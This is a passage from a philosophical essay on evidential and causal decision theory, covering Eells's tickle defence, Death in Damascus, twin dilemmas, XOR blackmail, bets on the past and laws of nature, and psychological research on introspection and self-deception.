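A causal agent has more trouble, because neither act is ratifiable for her. Once she becomes confident that she will flee, she believes that Death is waiting in Aleppo and would rather stay, but once she becomes confident that she will stay, she would rather flee. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have each developed versions of causal theory in which she deliberates until the two acts have equal value. If she has a suitable random device, she can then use it to flee with the probability she has reached. Khan gives this probability as 0.474 for a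 Death who is right 99 percent of the time, but the payoffs in the table yield about 0.449. Staying and fleeing have equal causal value when Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.45, and her probability that he is there is 0.01 plus 0.98 times her probability of fleeing. Khan's argument doesn't depend on which figure is right.

To see whether an evidential agent can reach the same answer, write s for the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f for the probability that he is there given that she flees. Then:

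V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f

Staying has the higher value when s + f is above 0.9, and fleeing does when it is below 0.9. The comparison here depends on the sum of the two conditional probabilities, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depended on their difference, which Huttegger's independence dynamics drives to zero. The independence dynamics brings s and f together, but it doesn't determine how their sum changes as they converge.

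Khan assumes that the two probabilities, s and f, approach each other at the same rate and meet at their average, which she calls the "shortest-path" assumption. She finds this more plausible than having only one of them change, since both reflect Death's reliability and the agent has no reason to trust one more than the other. But if s rises as fast as f falls, their sum never changes. An agent whose sum starts above 0.9 therefore ends up certain to stay, and one whose sum starts below 0.9 ends up certain to flee.

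Suppose that Death is right 99 percent of the time whether she stays or flees, so that s is 0.01 and f is 0.99. Their sum is 1, and they meet at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. Now suppose that Death is still right for 99 percent of people who stay but for only 85 percent of those who flee, so that f falls to 0.85. The sum is now 0.86, and the two probabilities meet at 0.43. Fleeing is then worth 4.7 and staying 4.3, so she flees. This modest change in Death's accuracy takes her from certainly staying to certainly fleeing, whereas it raises a causal deliberator's probability of fleeing only from about 0.449 to about 0.524.

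Under the shortest-path assumption, the difference in value between the two acts is also constant throughout deliberation, because it depends only on the sum. In the first case, staying is better by 1 both before and after she deliberates. Deliberation removes the correlation completely, as Eells wanted, but she does what she would have done without deliberating.

If the sum is exactly 0.9, the acts have equal value throughout, so her probability of fleeing never changes. She matches the causal answer only if she started with it. Khan reasonably doubts that this counts as reaching agreement through deliberation.

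Other paths to independence are possible. If s rose to meet f at 0.99, the agent would stay, and if f fell to meet s at 0.01, she would flee. To reach the causal answer by deliberating, she would need s and f to reach 0.45 just as her probability of fleeing reached the causal figure. If they met above 0.45, she would become certain of staying, and if they met below it, certain of fleeing. If they met at 0.45 too early or too late, she would be left with some other probability of fleeing. Khan shows that deliberation can reach the causal answer if the two processes run at exactly the right relative speeds, but Huttegger's theory doesn't require those speeds, and Khan considers such an agreement forced.

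She generalises the result to a wide range of problems with two acts and two states. If no combination of conditional probabilities both gives the acts equal evidential value and makes the state independent of the act, every path to independence ends in the same choice. This holds in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whenever the contents are independent of the choice. If some combination does both, as in Death in Damascus, the choice can depend on the path.

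This fits Sobel's earlier diagnosis that Eells's defence had seemed to work because Eells concentrated on problems with a dominant act. But disagreement over Death in Damascus doesn't clearly count against evidential theory. Philosophers have more often used such problems to criticise causal theory, which leaves the agent wavering or requires her to consult a random device. An evidential agent who stays because she expects to die in either city has a defensible reason. Khan's result counts against Eells's claim that the two theories agree, but it doesn't settle which is the better guide to action.

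The man in Sobel's cinema, who talks himself into a useless trip to the lobby, is a harder case for evidential theory. He would still go under Khan's shortest-path assumption. His probabilities for popcorn, 0.98 given that he goes and almost zero given that he stays, would both become about 0.49. Once popcorn is independent of his act, going has the higher value whenever the probability of popcorn is above 0.4.

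## Correlations that complete self-knowledge leaves in place

In his model, Huttegger assumes that the correlation between act and outcome fades as the agent learns what she believes and wants. In some problems it can't fade this way, because the outcome is tied to the act itself. An agent could know every belief, desire and rule behind her choice and still learn something about the outcome by choosing.

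### Exact copies

One such problem is a prisoner's dilemma against a duplicate. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent and her psychological twin, who each decide in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
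| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

Suppose that an agent and her twin are deterministic programs running the same code on the same inputs, and that she has a full description of that code and those inputs. She knows her probabilities, her utilities and her decision rule, which is more than Eells required, but she hasn't yet worked out what the code will output. Her twin is certain to make the same choice she does. Cooperating therefore has an evidential value of 1,000,000 and defecting has a value of 1,000, the same values they would have if she knew nothing about herself.

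Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be almost sure that the other shows 7336 too. The first display would be just as informative about the second if she had studied the circuit diagrams beforehand, unless she had used them to work out the sum.

Eells's derivation needs the extra premise that the act is uninformative about the state once we know the common cause, and that premise fails here. The common cause is the code that the agent shares with her twin. She knows the code but is still unsure what her twin will do, so her own act remains informative about the twin's.

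A defender of Eells could object that an ideal reasoner would know the output of any program she had a full description of. Standard probability theory gives probability one to everything that follows logically from what the agent knows. But an agent who has worked out the output already knows her act, and evidential theory then leaves the value of the alternative undefined. The correlation is complete as long as she doesn't know the output and both acts are possible. It disappears once she knows the output, but by then one of the acts is no longer an option.

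The twin needn't be an exact copy. As with Newcomb's predictor, evidential theory favours cooperating if he matches her choice more than 50.05 percent of the time, given what she knows about herself. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, says the tickle defence fails if the agent can't introspect well enough or if she regards herself as one of a group of agents who use a similar decision procedure.

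### Whether a copy's choice is a reason to cooperate

Causal theorists accept that the correlation is real but think it is only evidential. Since nothing the agent does in her room affects what her twin does in his, they conclude that she should defect, just as she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* lists Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce among those who defend this view. It lists Bar-Hillel and Margalit on the other side. They argued in 1972 that since the two acts must match, the twins can only both cooperate or both defect, and mutual cooperation is better.

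Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend cooperating. Their *functional decision theory* tells the agent to treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and to choose the output that would have the best results, rather than the one that would be the best news. Her twin computes the same function, so if the output is "cooperate", both cooperate. A Newcomb predictor with an accurate model of her also computes it, so she should take one box. The smoking lesion doesn't compute it and would be there whatever the function's output was, so she should smoke.

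They support this distinction with an argument about commitments. A causal agent who is offered a binding commitment to take one box, before the predictor makes his forecast, will accept because it causes him to put in the million. She will decline a binding commitment not to smoke because it would not improve her health. If even a causal agent treats the two offers so differently, the problems must differ in a way that matters for choice.

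Causal theory can explain the difference without conceding the point, because the first commitment affects a forecast that hasn't been made yet, whereas the forecast in Newcomb's problem has already been made. Joyce defends this view and holds that the problem rewards an irrational disposition, and that a rational person can't be faulted for missing the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays for a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it. They contrast this with a predictor who rewards only people who choose an option because it comes first alphabetically.

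*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* adds a case in which the advice depends on whether a programmer is changing one agent or both. If he can alter one of two identical agents after the copying, causal theory correctly says to make that agent defect. If he is writing the code that both will run, he should make it cooperate. This shows that a designer has reason to want cooperative code, but the two sides disagree about whether an agent already running the code has the same reason.

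Treutlein (2017) points out in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that if the predictor makes his forecast by simulating the agent, she can't know whether she is the real agent or the simulation, since a simulation that knew what it was would be useless for predicting her. She can't find out by introspection, because both have the same beliefs and desires. Suppose she thinks each is equally likely and cares only about the money that the real agent receives. Taking one box causes the million to be there if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 if she is the real agent, so even an agent who follows causal decision theory should take one box.

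### Medical cases and Newcomb's problem

Arif Ahmed holds that self-knowledge screens off the correlation in the medical cases but not in Newcomb's problem. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* he accepts the tickle defence for the smoking lesion, because a lesion would plausibly lead someone to smoke only through the desires and beliefs she has before deciding.

Ahmed doesn't think the defence extends to the prisoner's dilemma. Two people may resemble each other in what they want, but also in how they reason or carry out their decisions. A prisoner can know her own desires without knowing what she will conclude. With the payoffs above, she needs to be only slightly more than 50% confident that the other will choose as she does. Ahmed thinks that real people can reasonably be this confident, and that they should then cooperate. He also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

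Eells thought self-knowledge resolved both kinds of case. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, in the usual versions of the two problems, his defence leads an evidential agent to smoke and to take both boxes. They agree with Ahmed that the smoking case is a poor objection to evidential theory, partly because its statistics can't describe a population of evidential agents. If none of them would smoke, smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion among them.

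Whether Eells or Ahmed is right about Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. If he classifies people by a questionnaire about their tastes, an agent who knows her tastes knows everything his prediction is based on, and Eells's argument succeeds. If he runs her decision procedure on the problem she faces, he has a result that she won't have until she chooses, and Ahmed's position is better. The medical cases are easier for Eells because a lesion can't run anyone's decision procedure.

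### Selection by a common effect

Two facts can also become correlated because the agent has learned of something they both affect. Suppose two people toss fair coins in separate rooms, and a bell rings only if the results differ. Neither result is evidence about the other until the bell rings. Someone who has heard it and learns that one coin landed heads can infer that the other landed tails. The coins have no common cause, so no earlier state she could know about would screen off one result from the other.

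Yudkowsky and Soares use this kind of correlation in a problem called *XOR blackmail*, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true. He also forecasts, without error, whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

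- The house has termites.
- She will pay.

The letter explains all this and asks for the money. Should she pay?

```
termites  →  letter  ←  forecast of her act
```

Let t be her probability of termites before any letter arrives, and let T be everything she knows about her beliefs, desires and habits. Let a be the probability, given T, that she would pay on receiving the letter. Nothing about her character has any bearing on termites, so at this stage the two are independent:

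| | Probability | Does the letter arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Termites, would pay | t × a | No |
| Termites, would refuse | t × (1 − a) | Yes |
| No termites, would pay | (1 − t) × a | Yes |
| No termites, would refuse | (1 − t) × (1 − a) | No |

The letter eliminates the first and last rows. In the rows that remain, everyone who pays has a sound house and everyone who refuses has termites:

P(termites | letter, pay and T) = 0

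P(termites | letter, refuse and T) = 1

These equations hold for every value of a between zero and one. More self-knowledge changes a, which changes how likely she thinks termites are before she chooses:

P(termites | letter and T) = t(1 − a) / (t(1 − a) + (1 − t)a)

If t is 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Probability that she pays (a) | Termites, before she chooses | Termites if she pays | Termites if she refuses |
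|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.917 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

T would screen off termites from her act only if the second column equalled the third and fourth, which can't happen while both acts are possible. If a is one, she is certain to pay, and if a is zero, she is certain to refuse. In either case, the other act has no defined evidential value. For every value of a in between, paying is worth −1,000 and refusing −1,000,000, so an evidential agent pays.

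She gains nothing by being someone who pays. With t at 0.1, people who would refuse lose an average of $100,000 to termite damage. People who would pay lose $100,900, because they have the same average damage plus a nine in ten chance of paying $1,000. Both groups' houses have termites equally often, but refusers get the letter only when their houses have termites, and payers get it only when theirs don't.

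Causal decision theory recommends refusing to pay, because paying doesn't remove termites. Functional decision theory also recommends refusing, even though it recommends cooperating with a copy. The output of the agent's decision function affects whether she receives the letter, but not whether the house has termites. So someone who thinks a copy's choice is a reason to cooperate can consistently refuse to pay the blackmailer.

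Jeffrey's ratifiability test doesn't help the evidential agent, because this predictor foresees slips. If she supposes she has decided to refuse, a slip that made her pay would still mean that the house was sound, so paying looks better. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the only way to stop her paying is to make her certain she won't. They agree with Joyce that a theory can't be the correct theory of rational choice if it works only after someone else has found the right act and convinced the agent that she will perform it.

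This argument depends more on the predictor's accuracy than on the letter. As in Newcomb's problem, the correlation remains only if his forecasts are better than chance among people with exactly her self-knowledge. If he is right 90 percent of the time both about those who pay and about those who refuse, and t is again 0.1, the probability of termites is 0.012 if she pays and 0.5 if she refuses. With these stakes, she pays as long as he is right more than about 50.14 percent of the time.

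Casper describes a version of the smoking problem with the same structure. An honest, all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't smoke. With the numbers used earlier, her probability of cancer becomes 0.8 if she smokes and 0.1 if she abstains, whether or not she feels the urge. She abstains, although before the predictor spoke, knowing for certain whether she felt the urge was enough to make her smoke.

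### Paying to manage the news

Soares and Benja Fallenstein had published an earlier version of the blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, as a case that Eells's defence doesn't cover. An AI system that trades shares gives a probability of 0.4 percent to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the system's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal, and sends a message asking for $100 million only in two cases:

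- There is no scandal and the system will pay.
- There is a scandal and the system won't pay.

The message describes the whole arrangement. Given that the system pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so a system that follows evidential decision theory pays.

Before the message, the expected loss from the scandal was $600,000. A system that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, because it receives the message and pays in the 99.6 percent of cases when nothing is wrong. Under evidential theory, it should block the researcher's messages if it knows of the plan in advance, because paying is not evidence about the scandal until it reads one.

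A computer program may know its own utility function exactly, which makes the case harder to dismiss than the smoking lesion. But even if the system knows that it is the kind that pays, it can't conclude that the researcher must have predicted payment whether or not it now refuses, because a perfect predictor would have foreseen the refusal. A system that uses the chicken rule can't even establish that it is the kind that pays, because the rule prevents it from proving what it will do.

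In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) designed a case without an exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. Whenever it is red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

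John sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. If he refuses to pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, he may be in the second round and seeing a light he rigged in the first, so the red light is weaker evidence of tails. To avoid a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are indistinguishable, Isaacs and Levinstein make one light bright and the other dim, in random order. His probability of torture is then 0.867 if he pays. An evidential agent pays the dollar, although payers and refusers are tortured equally often.

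Isaacs and Levinstein say that no tickle can screen off this correlation, because what matters is what John actually chooses. They are right if his choices in the two rounds must match, which makes his self in the other round an exact copy. But suppose one disposition governs both choices, and each choice can depart from it independently. If John knew that disposition, his choice now would give him no further evidence about the other round, and according to evidential theory he should keep his dollar. The case is therefore only as resistant to self-knowledge as the duplicate prisoner's dilemma.

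### Bets on the past

A correlation can survive self-knowledge even without a predictor, a copy or a letter. In *Causal Decision Theory is False* (Ahmed 2010), Suzie must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, but that she is still free to take either bet. If she takes Bet 1, the past caused her to take Bet 1, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Evidential theory therefore recommends Bet 2. But Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false, and she can't change the past, so causal theory recommends Bet 1, even though she is certain to lose if she takes it.

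Ahmed makes P more precise in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Whether P is true therefore depends only on the state of the world that day and on what the laws are.

Introspection can't remove the correlation between her bet and P. However much she knows about her beliefs and desires, P has probability one given Bet 2 and zero given Bet 1, as long as both bets are possible. Only earlier facts that determine her act would screen it off from P, and if she knew those facts and could work out what followed, she would know which bet she would take.

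She needs to be confident of determinism. If it is false and nothing in the distant past settled her choice, P is false and Bet 2 loses $10. If her confidence in determinism is y whichever bet she takes, Bet 2 is worth 11y − 10 and Bet 1 is worth −1. Evidential theory favours Bet 2 only if y is above 9/11, or about 82 percent.

### Bets on the laws of nature

Ahmed's other case, from 2013, is a bet on the laws of nature. In the version in Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021), an agent thinks that a certain set of deterministic laws is probably true. She must endorse the laws by raising her hand or deny them by keeping it down, and she cares only about being right. Endorsing them seems obviously right, and is also right under evidential theory.

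Causal theory has trouble reaching this answer because of Lewis's standard account of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. On this account, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small violation of the actual laws would have produced the different act. Suppose the laws are true and the agent is going to endorse them. If she had denied them instead, they would have been violated, so the denial would have been correct too. If she is going to deny them, both answers are wrong by the same reasoning. So neither answer has an advantage if the laws are true, and denial is better if they are false. As *Decision-making under determinism* explains, even a slight doubt about the laws then seems to favour denying them.

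Elga shows that no amount of self-knowledge could make both the laws and the past independent of the agent's act. Let D be the proposition that the deterministic laws hold, and let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. Suppose that H has probability x, D has probability y, and neither probability changes with her act.

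1. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. So y can't be greater than x.
2. If she keeps it down and D is true, H must be false. So y can't be greater than 1 − x.
3. Adding the two limits gives 2y ≤ 1, so y is at most one half.

Anyone who is more than 50 percent confident of D and thinks both acts are possible must therefore treat her act as correlated with the laws, the past or both. The proof applies whatever else she knows. It also rules out Ramsey's claim that her choice is independent of everything except its effects, unless she counts the laws or the distant past among those effects.

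In a second problem, Elga supposes that the agent greatly prefers H to be true and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. Keeping it down is better by the same small amount whether or not H is true, as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem. Evidential theory and the main versions of causal theory value each act by averaging over what might happen on the supposition that the agent performs it. Elga proves that no theory that values acts this way can always recommend both keeping her hand down in this problem and endorsing the laws in the first.

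The causal theorist Joyce responds by denying that a bet on the past is a genuine Newcomb problem to which the dominance argument applies. Other causal theorists let the past depend on the act while holding the laws fixed. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* attributes the problem to the standard account of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. It proposes adding impossible worlds to that account, so that the laws can stay fixed when the agent considers an act they rule out. Alternatively, it proposes describing the bet with terms that always refer to the actual laws. These replies change which problems causal theory covers or what it holds fixed, so an agent can use them however little she knows about herself.

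## How well people know what drives their choices

Eells assumed that a rational agent knows what she believes and wants by the time she chooses. He was writing about ideal agents, but the smoker is supposed to be a person, and psychologists have studied how well people can say what drives their choices.

### Influences that people don't report

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people explain a choice by applying a general theory of what usually causes such choices, and their explanation is right only when the real cause is obvious and plausible.

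*Awareness of Unawareness* (Kozuch and Nichols, 2011) describes one of the experiments behind this claim. People memorised a list of word pairs and then named a laundry detergent. Those who had memorised "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide. Nearly all of them could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned a pair as a reason for their answer.

In an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people swallowed a dummy pill and then took electric shocks of increasing strength. The experimenters told one group that the pill would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach, which are typical effects of shock. This group accepted about four times as much shock as a group that expected unrelated effects such as itching, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only 3 of the 12 said they had blamed the pill.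 A typical answer was that the person had built radios as a teenager and perhaps got used to shocks.

These experiments bear on coverage, the condition that a reading must include every route from the common cause to the act. But the tickle defence doesn't require a smoker who feels her urge to know that a lesion caused it. Similarly, someone who notices that "Tide" has come to mind knows the last step before her answer, even if she has no idea why she thought of it. Nisbett and Wilson allow for this kind of knowledge, since they think people can know what they are attending to or intending, but not how one mental state leads to another.

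Another part of Nisbett and Wilson's review is a bigger problem for Eells. In most of the studies they reviewed, a manipulation changed what people did without significantly changing what they said they felt. For example, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues asked people to repeat a learning task that involved painful shocks, and gave some a good reason and others a poor one. Those with the poor reason learned faster the second time and had a weaker skin response to the shocks, as if the shocks hurt less, but they didn't report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson also asked the investigators how closely each person's report matched her behaviour. Only three replied that they still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero. If a change in how painful the shocks seemed was driving the behaviour in Zimbardo's experiment, people failed to report the state itself,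 as well as its cause.

Critics have questioned how much such results prove. Some objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's related studies found clear evidence that people did have access to them. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) reviews the later debate. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that reports are reliable if people describe their thoughts, without trying to explain them, during a task or within about five seconds of it. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out that some experiments ask people what influenced them only after a long series of judgements. Accuracy also varies a lot between tasks. When 13 stockbrokers estimated how much weight they gave to different facts about a company, their estimates correlated at only 0.34 with the weights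 that their choices implied, but people in some other experiments have been very accurate.

A craving is a favourable case for introspection because it is strong and the smoker can report it while she has it. But by the earlier calculation, evidential theory favours smoking only if she is right about her craving at least roughly 98 times in 100, and none of these studies measured how accurately people read their cravings.

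### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three of each person's trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Excluding two people who saw through the trick left 354 switched trials. People noticed 46 of these switches (13 percent) at once. Including every sign of suspicion in a later interview raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. People were no better at noticing switches between faces that looked very different than between similar ones.

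People who didn't notice that the face they chose had been switched usually explained a choice they hadn't made. Their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones they gave for their real choices. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) found very few differences in wording between the two. Some people mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had, which can't have been their reason for choosing the other one. A few mentioned a feature of the face they had really chosen, so some trace of the original reason survived.

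Vogel counts at least 60 studies that replicate the effect, known as *choice blindness*, with choices that range from jam and tea to political and moral opinions. In Vogel's own online experiment with 200 people, those who had no warning missed 58 percent of the switches, and those who knew about the switches and were trying to catch them still missed 24 percent. Politeness is an unlikely explanation, because in an eye-tracking study people's pupils widened when they reported a switch but hardly at all when they didn't. Poor memory doesn't explain the effect well either, since people in another study recognised the face they had chosen 84 percent of the time.

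Choice blindness bears on two of the conditions, that the self-knowledge is accurate and that the agent has it before she chooses. A reason someone makes up afterwards wasn't available to her while she was deciding, and it may be false. But a participant presumably knew which face she liked better when she pointed at it, so the experiment doesn't show that people are ignorant of their preferences when they choose. People also notice more switches when their original preference was strong, and an urge to smoke is likely to be stronger than a preference between two strangers' faces.

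The participants greatly overrated their ability to notice a switch. Of those who had missed every one, 84 percent said they would have noticed if anyone had tried such a trick on them. In five surveys, Kozuch and Nichols similarly found that people overestimated how much access they had to their own minds, particularly to their decisions, though they didn't claim access to everything.

Oddly, the tickle defence can depend on this overconfidence. Evidential theory uses the agent's own estimate of her accuracy, so it recommends smoking, the choice Eells considered correct, to a smoker who wrongly believes that she never misreads her urges. If she then reads Nisbett and Wilson and correctly decides that she is right only nine times in ten, the theory recommends abstaining, although neither her urge nor her risk of cancer has changed.

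### Choosing an act because it is a good sign

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people choose acts that merely indicate a good outcome. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), they told their 38 student recruits that the study was about the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each student held a forearm in cold water until the pain became too much. The experimenters then told the students that some people are born with a heart condition that shortens life and changes how exercise affects their tolerance of cold. They told some students that the condition raises tolerance after exercise, and told others that it lowers it. The students then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and put their arms back in the water.

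Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) report in *Self-deception as self-signalling* that most of the students changed how long they held out in whichever direction indicated a healthy heart. This couldn't improve their hearts, so they behaved like the evidential agent who gives up smoking to avoid a sign of the lesion.

The tickle defence explains why such behaviour should stop once a person understands it. If a student notices that she is keeping her arm in the water because she wants good news, she can explain the extra seconds without reference to her heart. People with bad hearts also want good news, so the extra seconds can reassure her only if she misreads her motive. The behaviour is therefore a test of how accurately people know their own motives.

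Some students sincerely denied having tried to change their tolerance. Quattrone and Tversky took them to be deceiving themselves, much as one person deceives another. Mele (1998) rejects that model in *Real Self-Deception*. He has argued that the wish for a healthy heart could have led the students both to hold out longer and to believe that they weren't doing so on purpose, without intending to deceive themselves. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that something in the student must have registered her natural tolerance for her to go beyond it. On either account, she did not accurately understand why she kept her arm in the water.

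The experiment was small, and what the students expected may have changed how painful the water felt, in which case some of them weren't choosing to hold out longer. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) reports four experiments that tested the idea with a different task. People tracked a dot on a screen as quickly as they could, after hearing that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. They deceived themselves only when they got vague feedback on their performance. Sloman's explanation is that vagueness lets people treat something they are doing deliberately as something they merely observe about themselves, and that precise feedback makes this harder.

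### The value of a good sign

Bodner and Prelec proposed a formal model of this behaviour in 1995, which they called *self-signalling*. It applies to a trait that matters to the agent, that her acts can reveal, and that she can't discover by introspection. Her acts have two kinds of value for her. One is the ordinary value of the outcome, and the other, *diagnostic utility*, is the pleasure or pain of what the act tells her about herself. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec write the total as:

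V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ × Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

Here x is the act, θ° is the agent's actual trait, and u is the value of the outcome. The sum runs over the traits θ she might have. v(θ) is how good it would feel to discover that she has θ, and p(θ | x) is the probability she gives to having it after seeing herself do x. The number λ is the weight she puts on such news.

In an illustrative case, a student can keep her arm in the water or pull it out. The pain of keeping it in has a value of −4 to her. She believes that 80 percent of people with healthy hearts keep their arms in, compared with 20 percent of people with bad hearts. Discovering that her heart is healthy would be worth 20 to her and discovering that it is bad would be worth 0, and λ is 0.5. If she starts out thinking that a healthy heart is as likely as not, keeping her arm in raises that probability to 0.8 and pulling it out lowers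 it to 0.2. Keeping it in is then worth −4 + 0.5 × 20 × 0.8 = 4, and pulling it out is worth 0.5 × 20 × 0.2 = 2.

| Her initial probability of a healthy heart | Value of keeping her arm in | Value of pulling it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |

If she is already certain about her heart, either way, she learns nothing about it from keeping her arm in, and doing so only hurts. At 0.8 confidence she is still tempted, because what she could learn is worth the pain, but at 0.9 it no longer is.

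The calculation assumes that the student ignores her own reason for holding on. If she realises that people with bad hearts also hold on to reassure themselves, holding on becomes a weaker sign of health. According to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, such awareness makes self-deception less convincing but may not end it. A person may still feel compelled to say reassuring things about herself even after they stop reassuring her.

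Self-signalling resembles evidential decision theory but differs in what motivates the act. An evidential agent who wants a healthy heart counts it in favour of keeping her arm in the water that doing so is evidence of a healthy heart, even though it has no effect on her heart. The self-signalling student keeps her arm in the water for the relief this causes. A causal decision theorist who cared enough about her peace of mind could do the same. So the cold-water experiment doesn't establish that people follow evidential theory, even if the self-signalling model explains the result correctly. But it suggests that in such cases people lack the self-knowledge that would make the act pointless.

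### Agents who are uncertain of their own minds

In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that this lack of self-knowledge is not just a quirk of human psychology. Timothy Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if an agent can know that it holds whenever it does. Isaacs and Levinstein deny that an agent's probabilities, utilities or available acts are luminous. Nobody can feel the difference between a probability of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. People can also be wrong about their options. John sees $100 on the pavement and decides to pick it up, but his back gives out as he bends down, so picking it up was never one of his options.

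Ordinary decision theory still applies to such agents, because it requires them to have probabilities and utilities but not to be certain what these are. However, it can recommend bad choices. Suppose that Jane's probability of rain is one half, but she thinks there is only an even chance that it is one half. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her probability of rain is *not* one half and costs her $1 if it is. By her probabilities, the bet is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50, so she should accept. But she is certain to lose because her probability of rain is in fact one half, although someone with exactly her beliefs could win a bet on the rain itself.

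Isaacs and Levinstein's remedy is to calculate expected value from the agent's probabilities *conditional on her actual decision situation*. If D is the true description of her probabilities, utilities and available acts, the amended theory replaces her probability P(X) with

P*(X) = P(X | D)

According to D, Jane's probability of rain is one half, so on the amended theory her bet is worth −$1 and she should refuse it. She doesn't have to know D. The theory already uses her actual probabilities and utilities to select an act, and the amendment also uses the fact that she has them. Evidential and causal theory can both be amended this way, and Isaacs and Levinstein call the results "self-confident".

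In one version of the smoking case, Susan would rather smoke than not, but isn't sure whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She thinks that people who prefer one of the brands are more likely to have a condition that causes cancer, but she isn't sure which brand she associates with it. Someone offers her a Camel. Accepting it would be evidence that she prefers Camels, so under ordinary evidential theory she may have to refuse. The amended evidential theory gives her actual preference a probability of one, so accepting can't be further evidence of it, and she should smoke. She can work this out without knowing her preference, because the same reasoning applies whichever brand she likes.

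The amended theory gives Eells's verdict even for an agent who lacks the self-knowledge he required, which offers an answer to Lewis's question about the partly rational agent. If the urge in the original smoking case counts as one of the agent's desires, the theory uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, even if her guesses about her urges are no better than chance.

A drawback of the theory is that an agent may be unable to understand why its advice is right. If she is offered a nickel to bet her life that her probabilities and utilities are exactly what they are, the theory recommends that she accept. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that she would probably expect to die and "curse the inexplicable madness" that made her do it. Frank Jackson has objected to theories of this kind on the grounds that a guide to action must be present to the agent's mind. Isaacs and Levinstein reply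 that ordinary decision theory doesn't meet this requirement either, because someone who thinks it will probably rain, but is very unsure how confident she is, can't tell which bets on rain it recommends.

That reply is fair, but the two failures differ in degree. An agent who is slightly wrong about her probability of rain will usually make nearly the right bets, whereas one who bets her life for a nickel makes a choice that looks disastrous from her own point of view. The amendment is easier to accept as advice to a designer, a case Isaacs and Levinstein use themselves. Someone who builds a robot that can't be certain of its own probabilities could still program it to choose as if it were.

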